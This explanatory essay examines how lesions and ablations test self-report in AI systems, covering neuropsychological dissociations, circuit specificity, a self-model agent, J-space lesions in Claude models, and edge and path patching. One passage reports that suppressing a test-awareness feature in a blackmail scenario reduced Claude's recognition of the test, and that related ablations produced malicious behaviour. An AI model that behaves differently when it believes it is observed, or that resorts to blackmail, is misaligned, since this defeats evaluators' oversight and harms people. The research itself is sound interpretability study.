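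A score of 50% is also ambiguous, because a system that says "same" on every trial would get that score too. Such a system may have combined the colours correctly but lost the ability to say "different". Scores well below 50% would mean that the system has information about both lamps but is treating one lamp's colour as the opposite, as it might if a replacement reversed the colour of C.

A language model reads its own output as it writes, so researchers also need to keep it from using that text to make the comparison. If it first writes that A is red and then that C is green, later layers can compare the two written words, even if the lesion has completely separated the cameras. The model should therefore give the comparison as a single word, before writing anything else.

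### Comparing two contents on the same side

If the system names single lamps with 97% accuracy but gets only 50% on comparisons across cameras, a disconnection is a reasonable explanation. Another is that comparing colours is more fragile than naming them. The calculation assumes that the system makes no mistakes in the comparison itself, and a lesion could easily introduce some.

The control is an equally hard comparison of two contents on the same side of the cut. The researcher asks whether A matches B and whether C matches D, questions that also require two colours and the same kind of answer. If the system gets about 94% on these and 50% on comparisons between cameras, fragility is no longer a good explanation. If it gets 50% on both, it has lost the ability to compare colours, and there is no reason to think it has been divided.

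Comparisons within a camera and across cameras must be equally hard for the intact system. If it scores 99% on both, one kind may still be much easier, because both scores are close to the maximum. The researcher could blur the images until the intact system makes some errors, then adjust them until it makes equally many on both kinds of comparison. It would also be best to use all four pairs across the cameras, in case one lamp is unusually hard to see.

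This control would not rule out one other explanation. The network may have one circuit for comparing lamps on the same camera and another for comparing them across cameras. A lesion that destroys only the second circuit would produce the same scores as a disconnection, even though the two colours could still be combined elsewhere in the network. The researcher should therefore test other tasks that use both colours. For example, the system could be told to name the colour of lamp C if A is red, and of lamp D if A is green. A system that uses only the right camera can get 75% on this task by always naming the colour of C, because C will be the correct lamp half the time and will have the same colour as D on half of the other trials. A score near 97% would show that the colour of A can still influence reports about the right camera, so the lesion has removed one kind of comparison and left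 the cameras connected.

### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists have argued about similar inferences for decades, usually from patients with brain damage. Bullinaria (2005) gives the standard definitions in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. A patient who does much better on one task than on another shows a single dissociation. Two patients with opposite single dissociations form a double dissociation. A patient known as KT could read every regular and invented word that researchers showed him, but only 47% of irregular words. Another, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Some researchers concluded that people have one mental route for applying spelling rules and another for recognising whole words.

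The result with the lamps, in which naming survives and comparison fails, is a single dissociation. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, use a damaged knee to illustrate the weakness of such results. Someone with this injury may walk normally but be unable to run. This doesn't show that walking and running use different joints, because running may demand more from the same one. Comparing lamps may likewise demand more than naming them.

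A lesion with the opposite effect would help to answer this objection. If another lesion prevented the system from naming colours but left its comparisons at 94%, comparison could not be just a harder version of naming. Even so, the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice warned in 1988 that a single system can produce some apparent double dissociations. These arise when two tasks depend on the same resource to different degrees, and Bullinaria calls them resource artefacts.

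Suppose a mild lesion leaves a system with 90% on one task and 70% on another, while a severe lesion leaves it with 30% and 40%. The system scores higher on the first task than on the second after the mild lesion, but lower after the severe one. Both scores are lower after the severe lesion, though, so both results could come from one resource that the severe lesion depleted further. To rule this out, one task's score must be higher after the first lesion, and the other task's score must be higher after the second. One resource can't produce that pattern if having more of it never lowers a score. With an artificial network, researchers can also increase the size of a lesion step by step and see whether the two scores cross, which they can't do with patients.

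Another difficulty is that damage to one part of the brain will change how the others work if the parts constantly influence one another. The psychologist Martha Farah criticised the "locality assumption" that the undamaged parts carry on as before, so that a patient's behaviour is normal behaviour minus the damaged part's contribution. She replied to commentators in *Interactions on the interactive brain* (1994).

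Ablation in an artificial network doesn't change the other weights, but the locality assumption can still be false. Later components receive altered input, and backup heads like those in GPT-2 small may start to compensate for the ablated heads. In the system with two cameras, a backup route could hide the loss of the usual connection. A lesion on the link between the cameras could also make the system worse at naming lamp A, even though the removed component played no part in naming it. The predictions for a clean disconnection therefore assume that the lesion's effects are mostly local, and testing the system on naming and unrelated tasks is partly a way to check this assumption.

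### A double dissociation in one network

The most direct challenge to the usual interpretation of double dissociations came from a lesioned artificial network. In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), the cognitive scientist David Plaut re-examined a network he and Shallice had built to study deep dyslexia. People with this reading disorder may read "river" as "ocean" and usually find concrete words easier than abstract ones.

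Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, trained a network to pronounce 20 concrete and 20 abstract words by way of their meanings. The words came in pairs that differ by one letter, such as "rope" and "role". The network represented meanings with 98 features, such as "found in woods" or "has duration". Concrete words averaged 18.2 features and abstract words averaged 4.7, to reflect the idea that concrete words bring more fixed properties to mind.

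Activity travelled along a direct pathway from letters to a layer of intermediate units and then to meanings. The units for meaning also exchanged activity with a group of "clean-up" units, which moved a rough or incomplete meaning towards the nearest word the network knew. Plaut and Shallice removed a random share of the connections at one location, tested all the words, and repeated this 50 times for each location and size of lesion. Some of the average percentages of words read correctly were:

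| Lesion | Concrete words | Abstract words |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of connections from letters to intermediate units | 52.7 | 25.4 |
| 10% of connections from intermediate units to meanings | 54.8 | 26.6 |
| 70% of connections from meanings to clean-up units | 28.4 | 42.7 |
| 70% of connections from clean-up units to meanings | 12.2 | 21.6 |

This is more than a resource artefact. The network did better on concrete words and worse on abstract words after losing 20% of the connections from letters than after losing 70% of the connections to the clean-up units. Two patients described by Bullinaria show a similar pattern. One read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words, while the other read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract words.

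The network uses the same units and connections for concrete and abstract words, but a neuropsychologist who saw only these scores might conclude that it has a separate module for each, as McClelland and Lupyan point out in their *Commentary on Thomas*. Plaut and Shallice explain that concrete words have enough features to engage the clean-up units strongly, so they can survive damage to the direct pathway. Abstract words get less help from the clean-up units and depend more on the direct pathway. Severe damage to the clean-up connections therefore harms concrete words more, while mild damage there affects both kinds about equally.

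Bullinaria thinks that his own work and Plaut's differ mainly in terminology. The two sites that Plaut and Shallice lesioned contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so someone could call them modules. The network is specialised, but its parts don't correspond to the categories that the tests compare. Similarly, a lesion that separates two kinds of self-report would show that they depend differently on some part of the model, but not that each has its own reporting system.

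### How much can individual lesions vary?

Plaut also warned about drawing conclusions from single cases, because lesions of the same size in the same network had varied effects. Malharin and colleagues report that lesions in either of Plaut's two locations sometimes produced the opposite deficit from the usual one. They then tested a simpler network, with one set of connections from letters to meanings and another among the units for meaning. They trained ten versions of it on 80 words, made ten copies of each to serve as simulated patients, and removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections at random. Removing connections from letters to meanings usually did more harm to abstract words, but at every level of damage, some of the 100 simulated patients did worse on concrete words.

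Their criterion was lenient, because they counted any network that did even slightly worse on concrete words. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism can be just the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose that random lesions of the same size affect two tasks equally on average, and that the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Among 1,000 lesions, about 23 will favour each task by 20 points or more. A researcher who reported the most striking lesion in each direction would have a convincing double dissociation from a system with no relevant divisions.

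This is a particular risk with AI systems because researchers can easily try thousands of lesions. Repeating the test with new questions would correct for luck in the choice of questions, but a lesion with unusual effects may show the same effects again. Researchers should therefore specify in advance which lesion they expect to divide the system, and report the results for the other lesions of the same size.

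Very small networks make such extremes more likely. Bullinaria describes early models in which a single unit contributed so much that removing it could produce dissociations in any direction. In his work with Nick Chater, apparent double dissociations turned into single ones as the networks became larger and spread their processing over more units. He recommends using tens or even hundreds of times more units than a task needs. Language models have far more components, but that may not be enough to prevent these extremes, because in the models with massive activations a few values can still matter more than thousands of others.

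Bullinaria later produced a double dissociation in a network that spread its processing widely. The network learned regular items, which followed a rule, and irregular items, which it had to learn individually. Regularity and frequent practice both protect an item from damage, so he gave the irregular items about 30 times as much practice to balance the two. Light damage mostly destroyed the regular items, and heavy damage mostly destroyed the irregular ones. These effects appeared at different rates depending on whether he removed units or individual connections, and certain amounts of each gave a full double dissociation. This required careful balancing, but Bullinaria notes that something similar could occur in language, where irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often. Researchers comparing two lesions of an AI system should therefore use the same kind of lesion and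 check whether training gave the model more practice on one of the tasks.

Chater concludes that, as a general principle, double dissociations can't reliably reveal cognitive structure, and that researchers have to judge each case on its merits. He thinks a single dissociation can still be informative. For example, some patients read whole words well but can't read invented ones, which is hard to explain with certain models of reading. The lamp test is useful for a similar reason. If the system compares the same colours that it reports, and makes no mistakes in comparing them, generic degradation should leave comparisons at least 94% accurate when single reports are 97% accurate. Accuracy of 50% would be hard to reconcile with generic degradation, especially if comparisons on the same camera remained accurate.

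### Does the damage stay with the targeted task?

A clean disconnection should not affect performance on unrelated tasks. Recent work on language models suggests that this will be hard to do by ablating whole attention heads and MLP layers. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits for six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, sentences like the one about Mary and John, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions.

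For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated how much every component mattered and selected the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the components they had selected in at least half of the examples. They then set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on all six tasks. To see whether the damage was specific, they calculated

specificity gap = drop in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits

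For example, a model might score 100% on addition, 20% without the addition circuit, and an average of 60% without one of the other five circuits. The gap is the difference between the two drops, 80 − 40 = 40 percentage points. If ablating any of the six circuits lowered the score equally, the gap would be 0.

With circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers, ablating a different task's circuit did about as much harm as ablating the task's own. The average gap was 0.7 points under one method of estimating importance and 5.4 under another. With circuits made of individual MLP neurons, the gaps were much larger, at 29.4 and 26.8 points.

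Li and Subramani also ablated randomly chosen components from outside each circuit, matching their number and type. Ablating the circuits of heads and layers usually did more damage than ablating these random sets, so the circuits would have passed a common test of importance. But a random control can show only that the chosen components matter more than most others, not that they matter more for addition than for other tasks. A researcher who ablates components that seem important for self-report should therefore also ablate the circuits for a few unrelated tasks. If those lesions harm self-report just as much, the original lesion probably damaged something that many tasks depend on.

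The circuits had many components in common. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six shared 14 MLP layers and three attention heads. One of those heads directed 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt, so it is an attention sink, which zeroing can disrupt. But zeros don't seem to be responsible for the lack of specificity, because the gaps for heads and layers were still only 1.6 and 6.9 points when Li and Subramani replaced activations with their means.

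Lesions of individual neurons have a different drawback, because the important neurons vary from one example to the next. The neurons in a task's circuit typically made up less than 5% of those that mattered for any one example, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and layers. A lesion of neurons could therefore affect only one task but still miss most of what the model uses on a particular question. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, ablating the neuron circuit did not lower accuracy.

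Some lesions of whole components had fairly specific effects. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components that the addition circuit did not share with another task's circuit, accuracy on addition fell by 95%, compared with 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, ablating the components outside the shared core harmed other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit contained them. None of the tasks involved self-report or several steps of reasoning, and larger models may have more room for separate circuits. But the results make it risky to assume that a lesion is narrow just because the researcher found its target by studying one task.

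### What would the ideal result leave undecided?

Suppose every test with the lamps goes as well as possible. The system names all four colours with 97% accuracy and gets 94% on comparisons within each camera, but 50% on comparisons across cameras. It can't combine the cameras' colours in any other task, and it does everything else as well as before. This would be strong evidence that the system has lost joint access to what the two cameras record.

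The result would still be compatible with either one or two reporting systems. For example, two security offices might answer questions by telephone. One has a single guard, who can see only one of two cameras at a time and forgets each picture when switching. The other has two guards who never talk to each other, each watching one camera. Both offices can name any lamp and compare two lamps on the same camera, but neither can compare lamps across cameras. Callers get the same answers from both offices, so they can't tell how many guards each one has. Someone would have to look inside the offices, just as a researcher would have to trace which components of the AI system produce the reports about each camera.

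Even if two separate groups of components produced the reports, that would not show that there were two subjects. The system may have no experiences, and therefore no subjects, before or after the lesion. If it does have experiences, they might remain unified without joint access, as Bayne and Chalmers think probably happened in Sperling's experiment with a grid of letters.

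## What have lesions of self-report in AI systems shown?

In the simplest experiment of this kind, reported in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Yin Jun Phua of the Institute of Science Tokyo lesioned an artificial agent's self-model. The agent moves around a grid, sees a noisy version of one of two cues, and goes to one of two zones to indicate which cue it saw. On half the trials it must then give a confidence between 0 and 1. Anything above 0.5 counts as a bet, which wins a point if the decision was right and loses one if it was wrong. Anything lower counts as not betting and scores 0.

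### An agent that can't judge its own answers

The agent stores what it has seen in a workspace, a memory with four slots. The part that chooses actions reads the workspace directly. The self-model reads the workspace, a second memory and the agent's intended action, and condenses these 89 numbers into a summary. The confidence output reads only that summary. The agent learned to imitate a program that always picks the right move, and the confidence output learned to predict whether the agent's decision would be right.

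Phua trained 20 agents from different random starting points and tested each one first intact and then with the self-model's summary set to zero.

| | Intact | Self-model set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Confidence | Higher when right | About 0.54 on every trial |

"Type-2" means that the score measures how well an agent judges its own answers. Here the AUROC is the probability that the agent is more confident on a randomly chosen correct trial than on a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The intact agents were therefore good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and the lesioned agents couldn't do it at all.

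Phua compares the result to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can distinguish things they say they can't see. He stresses, however, that the agents are not conscious. No lesion spared the agents' confidence judgements while impairing their decisions, so the result is a single dissociation by neuropsychologists' definition, although the paper calls it a double one.

### How much did the wiring guarantee?

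Let z be the self-model's summary and g the function that turns it into a confidence c, so that c = g(z). The lesion sets z to 0 on every trial, so c is always g(0). Every comparison between a correct trial and a wrong one is then a tie, and the AUROC is exactly 0.50. We could have worked this out from the wiring diagram, which also shows that the lesion can't affect the agent's decisions, because the part that makes them never reads z. Phua chose this wiring so that the lesion would leave decisions intact. The difference of 0.3 percentage points may just come from testing on different episodes.

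The wiring did not guarantee the score of 0.92, because the agents had to learn to judge their own decisions. One of the 20 failed, scoring about 0.5 with its self-model intact. The successful self-models did more than compress their input. Their summaries varied along only about two dimensions, but predicted whether a decision was correct 5.1 AUROC points better than a standard compression method did.

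The experiment can't show whether an agent needs a separate self-model to judge its own answers. A researcher could test this by training another agent whose confidence output reads the workspace directly and checking whether it also reaches 0.92.

The confidence of 0.54 is probably an artefact of using zeros. When the summary is zero, the output depends only on fixed numbers in the later layers. An agent that could no longer distinguish its right decisions from its wrong ones, but retained the information that it was usually right, should report about 0.88 every time. If 88.2% of decisions are correct, a constant confidence of 0.88 gives an average training loss of 0.36, compared with 0.64 for a constant 0.54. Optimal ablation would therefore have produced a more confident agent with the same AUROC of 0.50, because any constant confidence gives that AUROC.

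The lesioned agent looks unsure if we judge it by its average confidence, but sure of itself if we judge it by its bets. Its average confidence of 0.54 is just above the threshold for betting, so an agent that always reports 0.54 bets on every trial and earns 0.882 − 0.118 = 0.76 points on average.

Phua also replaced the summary with noise, or shuffled it, and the AUROC again fell to about 0.50. These controls are useful because they don't rely on zeros. But the wiring guarantees these results too, on average, if the replacement carries no information about the current trial. The controls would be a stronger test in an agent whose confidence could also receive information by another route.

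### Removing what the agent reports on

A more informative control leaves the self-model intact and empties the workspace. This lowered the AUROC to 0.49, from 0.86 for intact agents scored in the same way. (The baseline is lower than 0.92 here because agents that made no mistakes, for which the AUROC is undefined, were given a score of 0.50.) The self-model still received the second memory and the agent's intended action, so the wiring alone did not guarantee this result. The agents refused to bet on 13.6% of trials, up from 4.4%, though this varied a lot between agents.

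One lesion removed the agent's self-model and the other removed much of what the self-model had to report on, but both produced an AUROC of about 0.5. A researcher who saw only that score couldn't tell which lesion had been made. The spread of the agent's confidence and its performance on the task would help, because an agent without a self-model reports the same confidence every time but still makes good decisions.

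The paper's second experiment comes closer to testing whether an agent can use two contents together. The agent saw two cues, which reached it only through the workspace, and had to report one early and the other late. With four slots it got both right in 99.5% of episodes, with two slots in 28.1%, and with none in 0%. The result with two slots might look like a failure to combine two contents that are each still available. But accuracy on decisions during the report periods also fell, from 89.2% to 19.6%, where guessing would give 14.3%. The agents had mostly lost the cues themselves. (The two scores must count decisions differently, since an agent can't get both reports right more often than it gets either one right.)

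Reports can also collapse without any lesion. In the third experiment, agents with a workspace but no self-model reported the cues perfectly until Phua added noise to the workspace, leaving all the connections in place. Noise only 4% as large as the workspace's normal variation reduced accuracy to 75%, and 10% noise reduced it to near chance.

### Finding what a language model is disposed to say

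Nobody built a self-model into Claude, a family of language models made by Anthropic, so there is no obvious component to remove. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic instead looked for directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to say a particular word.

Their method is called the Jacobian lens. It has three steps:

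1. For each layer, calculate how a tiny change in one token's residual stream would change the final layer's stream, at that token and at all later ones.
2. Average the result over many positions in 1,000 texts. This gives a matrix J for each layer.
3. Multiply J by W, the matrix that the model uses to turn its final stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

Each row of WJ is a direction for one token. If the stream is far along the direction for "spider", the model is disposed to say "spider" at some point, even if it never does. The averaging separates words the model could say, given the occasion, from words that a state happens to produce in one text.

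For example, the researchers gave Claude the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" became active, although the word appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. When they swapped the activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

The J-space is the set of states made by adding a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations, but it seems to have a special role in reports. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They then split the representation of each item into the part inside the J-space, which held 6 to 7% of its variance, and the rest. Replacing the J-space part with another item's put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials.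 Making a swap of the same size in the rest of the representation did so in 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers held the relevant J-space directions at their original values.

The researchers had selected the J-space's directions for their effect on the model's words, so some advantage was to be expected. But the last result suggests that these reports have no other effective route.

### Removing the ten strongest directions

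To lesion the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active directions at each token and removed the stream's component along each one. They did this in every layer within a band. They spared the directions for any words among the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, because they wanted to disrupt the model's internal reasoning and not the word it was about to produce.

They compared light, medium and heavy lesions, which covered different ranges of layers. On two-step questions like the one about the spider, the intact model was almost always right and the heavily lesioned model was almost always wrong. On ordinary text, the lesion changed the model's most likely next token much less often. When it did, the new prediction was usually fluent and plausible but generic. In one passage, the intact model's prediction depended on working out a botanist's nationality from a species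 name, and the lesioned model failed to use that nationality. This looks more like missing information than false information, which would more likely have produced some other specific nationality.

The lesion is a zero ablation, because it sets the amount along each direction to zero rather than to its average. This matters only if the averages are far from zero. The directions for most words are inactive most of the time, so their averages may be close to zero. But the residual stream can contain large constants, as the massive activations show, and a search for the most active directions might pick some that are active whatever the text is about. Setting each amount to its average instead would test whether the difference matters.

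Normalisation is less of a concern here than it was for massive activations. If the lesion removed a tenth of the stream's squared length, normalisation would enlarge what remained by about 5% (a factor of 1/√0.9), compared with a hundredfold in the earlier example. But this lesion is repeated over many layers, so small effects could add up.

As a control, the researchers removed random directions over the same layers as the medium lesion. If the stream has 10,000 dimensions, ten random directions hold a thousandth of its squared length on average, while the ten most active J-space directions should hold far more. Unless the random change is enlarged to match, this control has the same weakness as comparing the effect of zeroing four massive activations with that of zeroing four ordinary ones.

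### Comparing a lesioned model with a weaker intact one

The researchers tested the lesioned Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks and compared it with an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model.

| Result in Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no loss, even after a heavy lesion | Multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, copying an answer from a passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
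| Fell well below intact Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a cipher, completing analogies, summarising, trivia, two-step questions, translation, writing sonnets |
| Depended on how the model answered | School mathematics problems, which survived much better when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly |

Haiku, the weaker model, is a useful baseline for general degradation. If the lesion had only made Sonnet less capable, we might expect it to behave like a smaller model, with somewhat lower scores on most tasks. Instead, the lesioned Sonnet did worse than Haiku on seven tasks and about as well as before on five. This evidence is weaker if both intact models get nearly everything right on those five, because the tasks may then be too easy to reveal any damage.

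The form of the answers could also explain some of the pattern. In the five spared tasks the model chooses from a few options, gives a label or copies something, while several of the impaired tasks require long texts. If general damage left each word with a 99% chance of being right, a one-word answer would be right 99% of the time, but a 100-word text would be free of errors only 37% of the time.

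Length can't be the whole explanation. The two-step questions have short answers, yet the lesion nearly abolished the model's ability to answer them. In mathematics, longer answers survived better. Whether the model has to find the answer unaided may matter more. Multiple-choice exams and trivia both test factual knowledge, but the lesion harmed performance only on trivia, where the model isn't shown the right answer among a set of options. In the test with the lamps, a researcher should therefore ask for single colours and comparisons in the same format, or the format could create a difference that looks like a disconnection.

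Gurnee and colleagues think that writing out intermediate steps helps the model because it no longer has to hold them internally. This supports the earlier worry that a lesioned model could use its own text to reconnect what the lesion had separated.

### Saying French and writing Spanish

Lesions alone can't rule out that the impaired tasks are just harder. Swapping two directions gives better evidence, because it should produce a specific wrong answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and exchanged the directions for "Spanish" and "French" while the model read the question. The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it still noticed an inserted French sentence. Results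 were similar across eight passages.

General damage explains this result poorly, since it would not be expected to produce "French" in particular. The result suggests that the model uses one representation of the language for reports and flexible reasoning, and can use others for writing.

A model that says "French" while writing Spanish would also look divided to anyone who didn't know about the swap. But the researchers supplied the conflicting content, as in the earlier example where a resampled activation carried the information that lamp C was green. The swap didn't cut any connection between the two uses of the language. It showed that they could already work separately in the intact model.

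### A double dissociation in naming and avoiding

Another experiment produced opposite effects by lesioning the same content in different layers. The researchers gave the model sentences that imply something without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They then asked it to name either the country described or a country *not* described. They removed the direction for the implied answer ("France" in this example) on 63 items where the intact model did both tasks reliably.

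| Where they removed the direction | Naming France | Avoiding France |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the J-space's working range | Almost unchanged | About five times as many failures |
| Late in that range | Worse | Better |

The late lesion made the model less likely to say "France" whatever the instruction, so the model did worse when France was the right answer and better when it was the wrong one. The early lesion seems to have removed information the model needs to avoid saying the word. As a control, the researchers suppressed a different answer from the same category by the same amount at the early layers. This had a much smaller effect on avoidance.

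This pattern meets the stricter standard for a double dissociation. Naming is better after the early lesion and avoidance is better after the late one, which one limited resource can't easily explain. But the pattern doesn't suggest two reporters, because a single process that first checks whether a word is allowed and later pushes it towards the output would be enough to produce it.

### Lesions of reports about experience

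The researchers also lesioned the J-space while Claude models narrated their stream of consciousness. They removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, but only in the first third of the layers in which the J-space seems to operate. In the intact models, "thinking" was among the ten strongest directions at 58% of the token positions and layers examined, "feeling" at 17% and "conscious" at 7%.

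The lesioned models still wrote fluently about their own processing, but in detached, mechanical language. Gurnee and colleagues measured this by having Claude Opus 4.6 make three yes-or-no judgements about each response, which they averaged into a score for experiential language. The score fell sharply in Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It fell less when the researchers asked direct questions, such as "What's it like to be you, right now?", after some encouragement to speak openly.

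For this experiment they used a stricter control, which matches the size of the change. If the lesion would move a state from h to h′, its size is the distance

‖h′ − h‖

The control moves the state by the same distance, at the same layer and token, in some other way. The controls for Sonnet 4.5 included weakening activity along the one or ten directions in a large collection that best matched the current state. Some collections contained the model's own activations on unrelated texts, with or without their J-space part. Others contained sparse autoencoder features, including one limited to those least tied to particular words.

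This control is better than using random directions because it also removes something present in the state. In the stream-of-consciousness experiment, such changes left the score near its normal level, so a disturbance of this size at these layers isn't enough by itself to flatten the language.

The controls move the model's activations as far as the J-space lesion does, but they aren't matched for how much they disrupt the model. A control's change may have no effect on later layers, as is the case with harmless departures from natural states. A stricter test would enlarge the control changes until they disrupted ordinary text prediction as much as the J-space lesion did, and then compare the descriptions of experience.

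A second problem is that the lesion and the measurement overlap. The lesion removes directions that make the model more likely to say words such as "feeling", and the score measures how much the model writes about feeling. Sparing the most likely next tokens protects the words the model is about to say, but not those it might have said several sentences later. As with Phua's agents, part of the result may follow from how the researchers set up the experiment. The models might have lost only the vocabulary and kept whatever internal states it would have described, if there were any. Asking the models to make choices instead of writing descriptions would help to distinguish a loss of words from a loss of states.

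### Was the damage specific to self-report?

Gurnee and colleagues used story-writing to check whether the lesion caused a general decline. A model graded each story from 0 (incoherent) to 10 (publishable). The lesion reduced story quality only modestly but still reduced experiential language in the stories, so a general loss of writing ability is unlikely to explain the change in tone.

The same result shows that the lesion also affected what models wrote about other people. When asked to describe the experience of someone opening a letter from a person they hadn't heard from in years, lesioned models produced something closer to a log of events. The researchers conclude that the J-space supports rich descriptions of experience, whether they concern the model or someone else. Since the lesion affects both kinds of description equally, it is hard to call it a lesion of introspection.

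Removing more directions, or using later layers, tended to make the responses incoherent rather than just flat. In Haiku 4.5, the lesion damaged coherence before it noticeably changed how the model described experience. Larger models may keep coherence and descriptions of experience more separate. Alternatively, flat language may be an early stage of a general decline, and Haiku may pass through it too quickly for anyone to notice. The story scores are evidence against this second explanation in the larger models. Plotting experiential language and coherence together for each model as the lesion grows would help show whether the first falls before the second by more than chance would predict.

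Removing reportable content can change what a model says it recognises, as well as its tone. In a test scenario that gave Claude an opportunity for blackmail, the model said that the scenario was a test in 28 of 50 runs, but in only 10 after one feature associated with words such as "fake" and "suspicious" was suppressed. In related experiments, ablating representations of being in a test also led to malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. Phua could remove the agents' reports without affecting their actions because the two had separate inputs, whereas in Claude the same contents seem to influence both.

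### How neuroscientists read the results

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache compare the J-space with the human brain. They helped develop the theory that the brain has a global workspace, which makes selected information available to many specialised processes that otherwise work unconsciously. On their view, being conscious of something is the same as having it in this workspace. They think the pattern of spared and impaired tasks resembles the division in humans between automatic processing and deliberate reasoning.

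They also point out important differences. The brain sustains the contents of its workspace through loops of activity, while a transformer processes each token in a single forward pass, although it can feed its own output back in. The J-space also has no neurons of its own, because its directions run through the same units that carry everything else. They doubt that removing the J-space would produce anything like the loss of consciousness in sleep or coma.

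Dehaene and Naccache expect critics to object that none of this bears on whether it is like anything to be Claude. They think the problem will dissolve once science explains how conscious information is processed. Someone who thinks experience is a further question can accept all the experimental results and still reject that conclusion.

They suggested several further tests, including the one on naming and avoiding. Another checks whether the model can connect words across a gap. For example, every sequence that begins with "violin" ends with "river", with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent. Longer gaps may be harder for the intact model too, so this test needs the same control as the comparisons between lamps, with the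 adjacent version made as difficult as the long-gap one.

Anthropic invited this commentary, and its authors discussed the experiments with the team while the work was still changing. Neel Nanda, who leads research on interpreting language models at Google DeepMind, provides more independent evidence. He replicated some of the findings on a model with publicly available weights, and Anthropic published his account alongside the others in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues).

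### Two J-spaces in one model

Neither Phua nor Gurnee and colleagues tested for two separate reporters. Phua's agents had one confidence output, which either received information or didn't. Gurnee and colleagues removed whichever J-space contents were strongest, and did not try to separate two groups of contents while leaving both intact. Dehaene and Naccache note that Claude has no hemispheres, but say it would be interesting to see whether a suitably partitioned model could have two J-spaces that sometimes disagree, as the hemispheres of a split-brain patient may.

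Anyone who tries this will first need to measure how far an intact model already keeps its contents apart. Gurnee and colleagues asked models to copy a sentence while concentrating on two things at once. When the two were citrus fruits and farm animals, a token with one in the J-space also had the other 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected if they appeared independently. When the model had to think about citrus fruits and also solve an arithmetic problem, the figure was only 9%, compared with an expected 29%. The fruit and the answer to the problem tended to appear at different words of the copied sentence. These models had no lesion, but a researcher who found the same pattern after one might take it for a division.

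## Which ways of cutting could tell disconnection from degradation?

A disconnection is a broken link, but most of the lesions described so far remove a component. Suppose a component in the system with two cameras carries the colour of lamp A, and two later parts of the network use it, one to name the lamp and the other to compare it with lamp C. Ablating the component deprives both parts of the colour, so the system loses content and can neither name A nor compare it with anything. To get the pattern of a clean disconnection, a researcher has to stop the colour reaching the comparing part and leave the naming part alone.

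### Cutting a link instead of removing a component

Li and Janson describe a network as a graph whose nodes are its components. An edge joins two nodes if one takes the other's output as a direct input. Node ablation replaces a component's output for every component that receives it, while edge ablation replaces it for only one of them. Ablating a node has the same effect as ablating all its outgoing edges with the same replacement value.

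A two-layer network shows the difference. The first layer doubles the input and adds the result to the stream. The second layer triples what is now in the stream and adds that too. If the input is 1, the output is 1 + 2 + 9 = 12. Now suppose a researcher replaces the first layer's output of 2 with 10, its output when the input is 5.

| | First layer adds to the output | Second layer reads | Second layer adds | Output |
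|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Node ablation of the first layer | 10 | 1 + 10 = 11 | 33 | 44 |
| Edge ablation, first layer to second | 2 | 1 + 10 = 11 | 33 | 36 |

In a transformer, readers take their input from the residual stream, which is a sum. The researcher therefore changes only the copy of the stream that one reader receives:

reader's input = stream − A(x) + a

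Every other component that reads the stream receives it as usual. An attention head has three separate inputs. Its queries and keys determine which tokens it attends to, and its values determine what it copies from them. Li and colleagues, who ablated connections in GPT-2 small, suggest treating the three as separate nodes to make cuts more precise.

Edge ablation changes less of the network than node ablation, but it can produce a contradiction that node ablation can't. In the intact network, every part that reads from a component receives the same value. After an edge cut, the naming part may receive "red" for lamp A while the comparing part receives "green". Any later part that uses both outputs then processes a combination that never occurs naturally.

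### Path patching

An edge covers only the direct link between two components. If the naming part writes the colour back into the residual stream, the comparing part can read it from there, and cutting the direct link may seem to have no effect. Path patching tests whole routes from the input to the output. Wang and colleagues introduced a simple version for their work on GPT-2 small, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any number of routes. Their method has four steps:

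1. Choose a reference input and a counterfactual input, such as two sentences that differ in one fact.
2. Rewrite the network so that each reader has its own copy of everything that leads to it. This gives one copy of the input for every route.
3. Feed the reference input into the routes that supposedly matter, and the counterfactual input into all the others.
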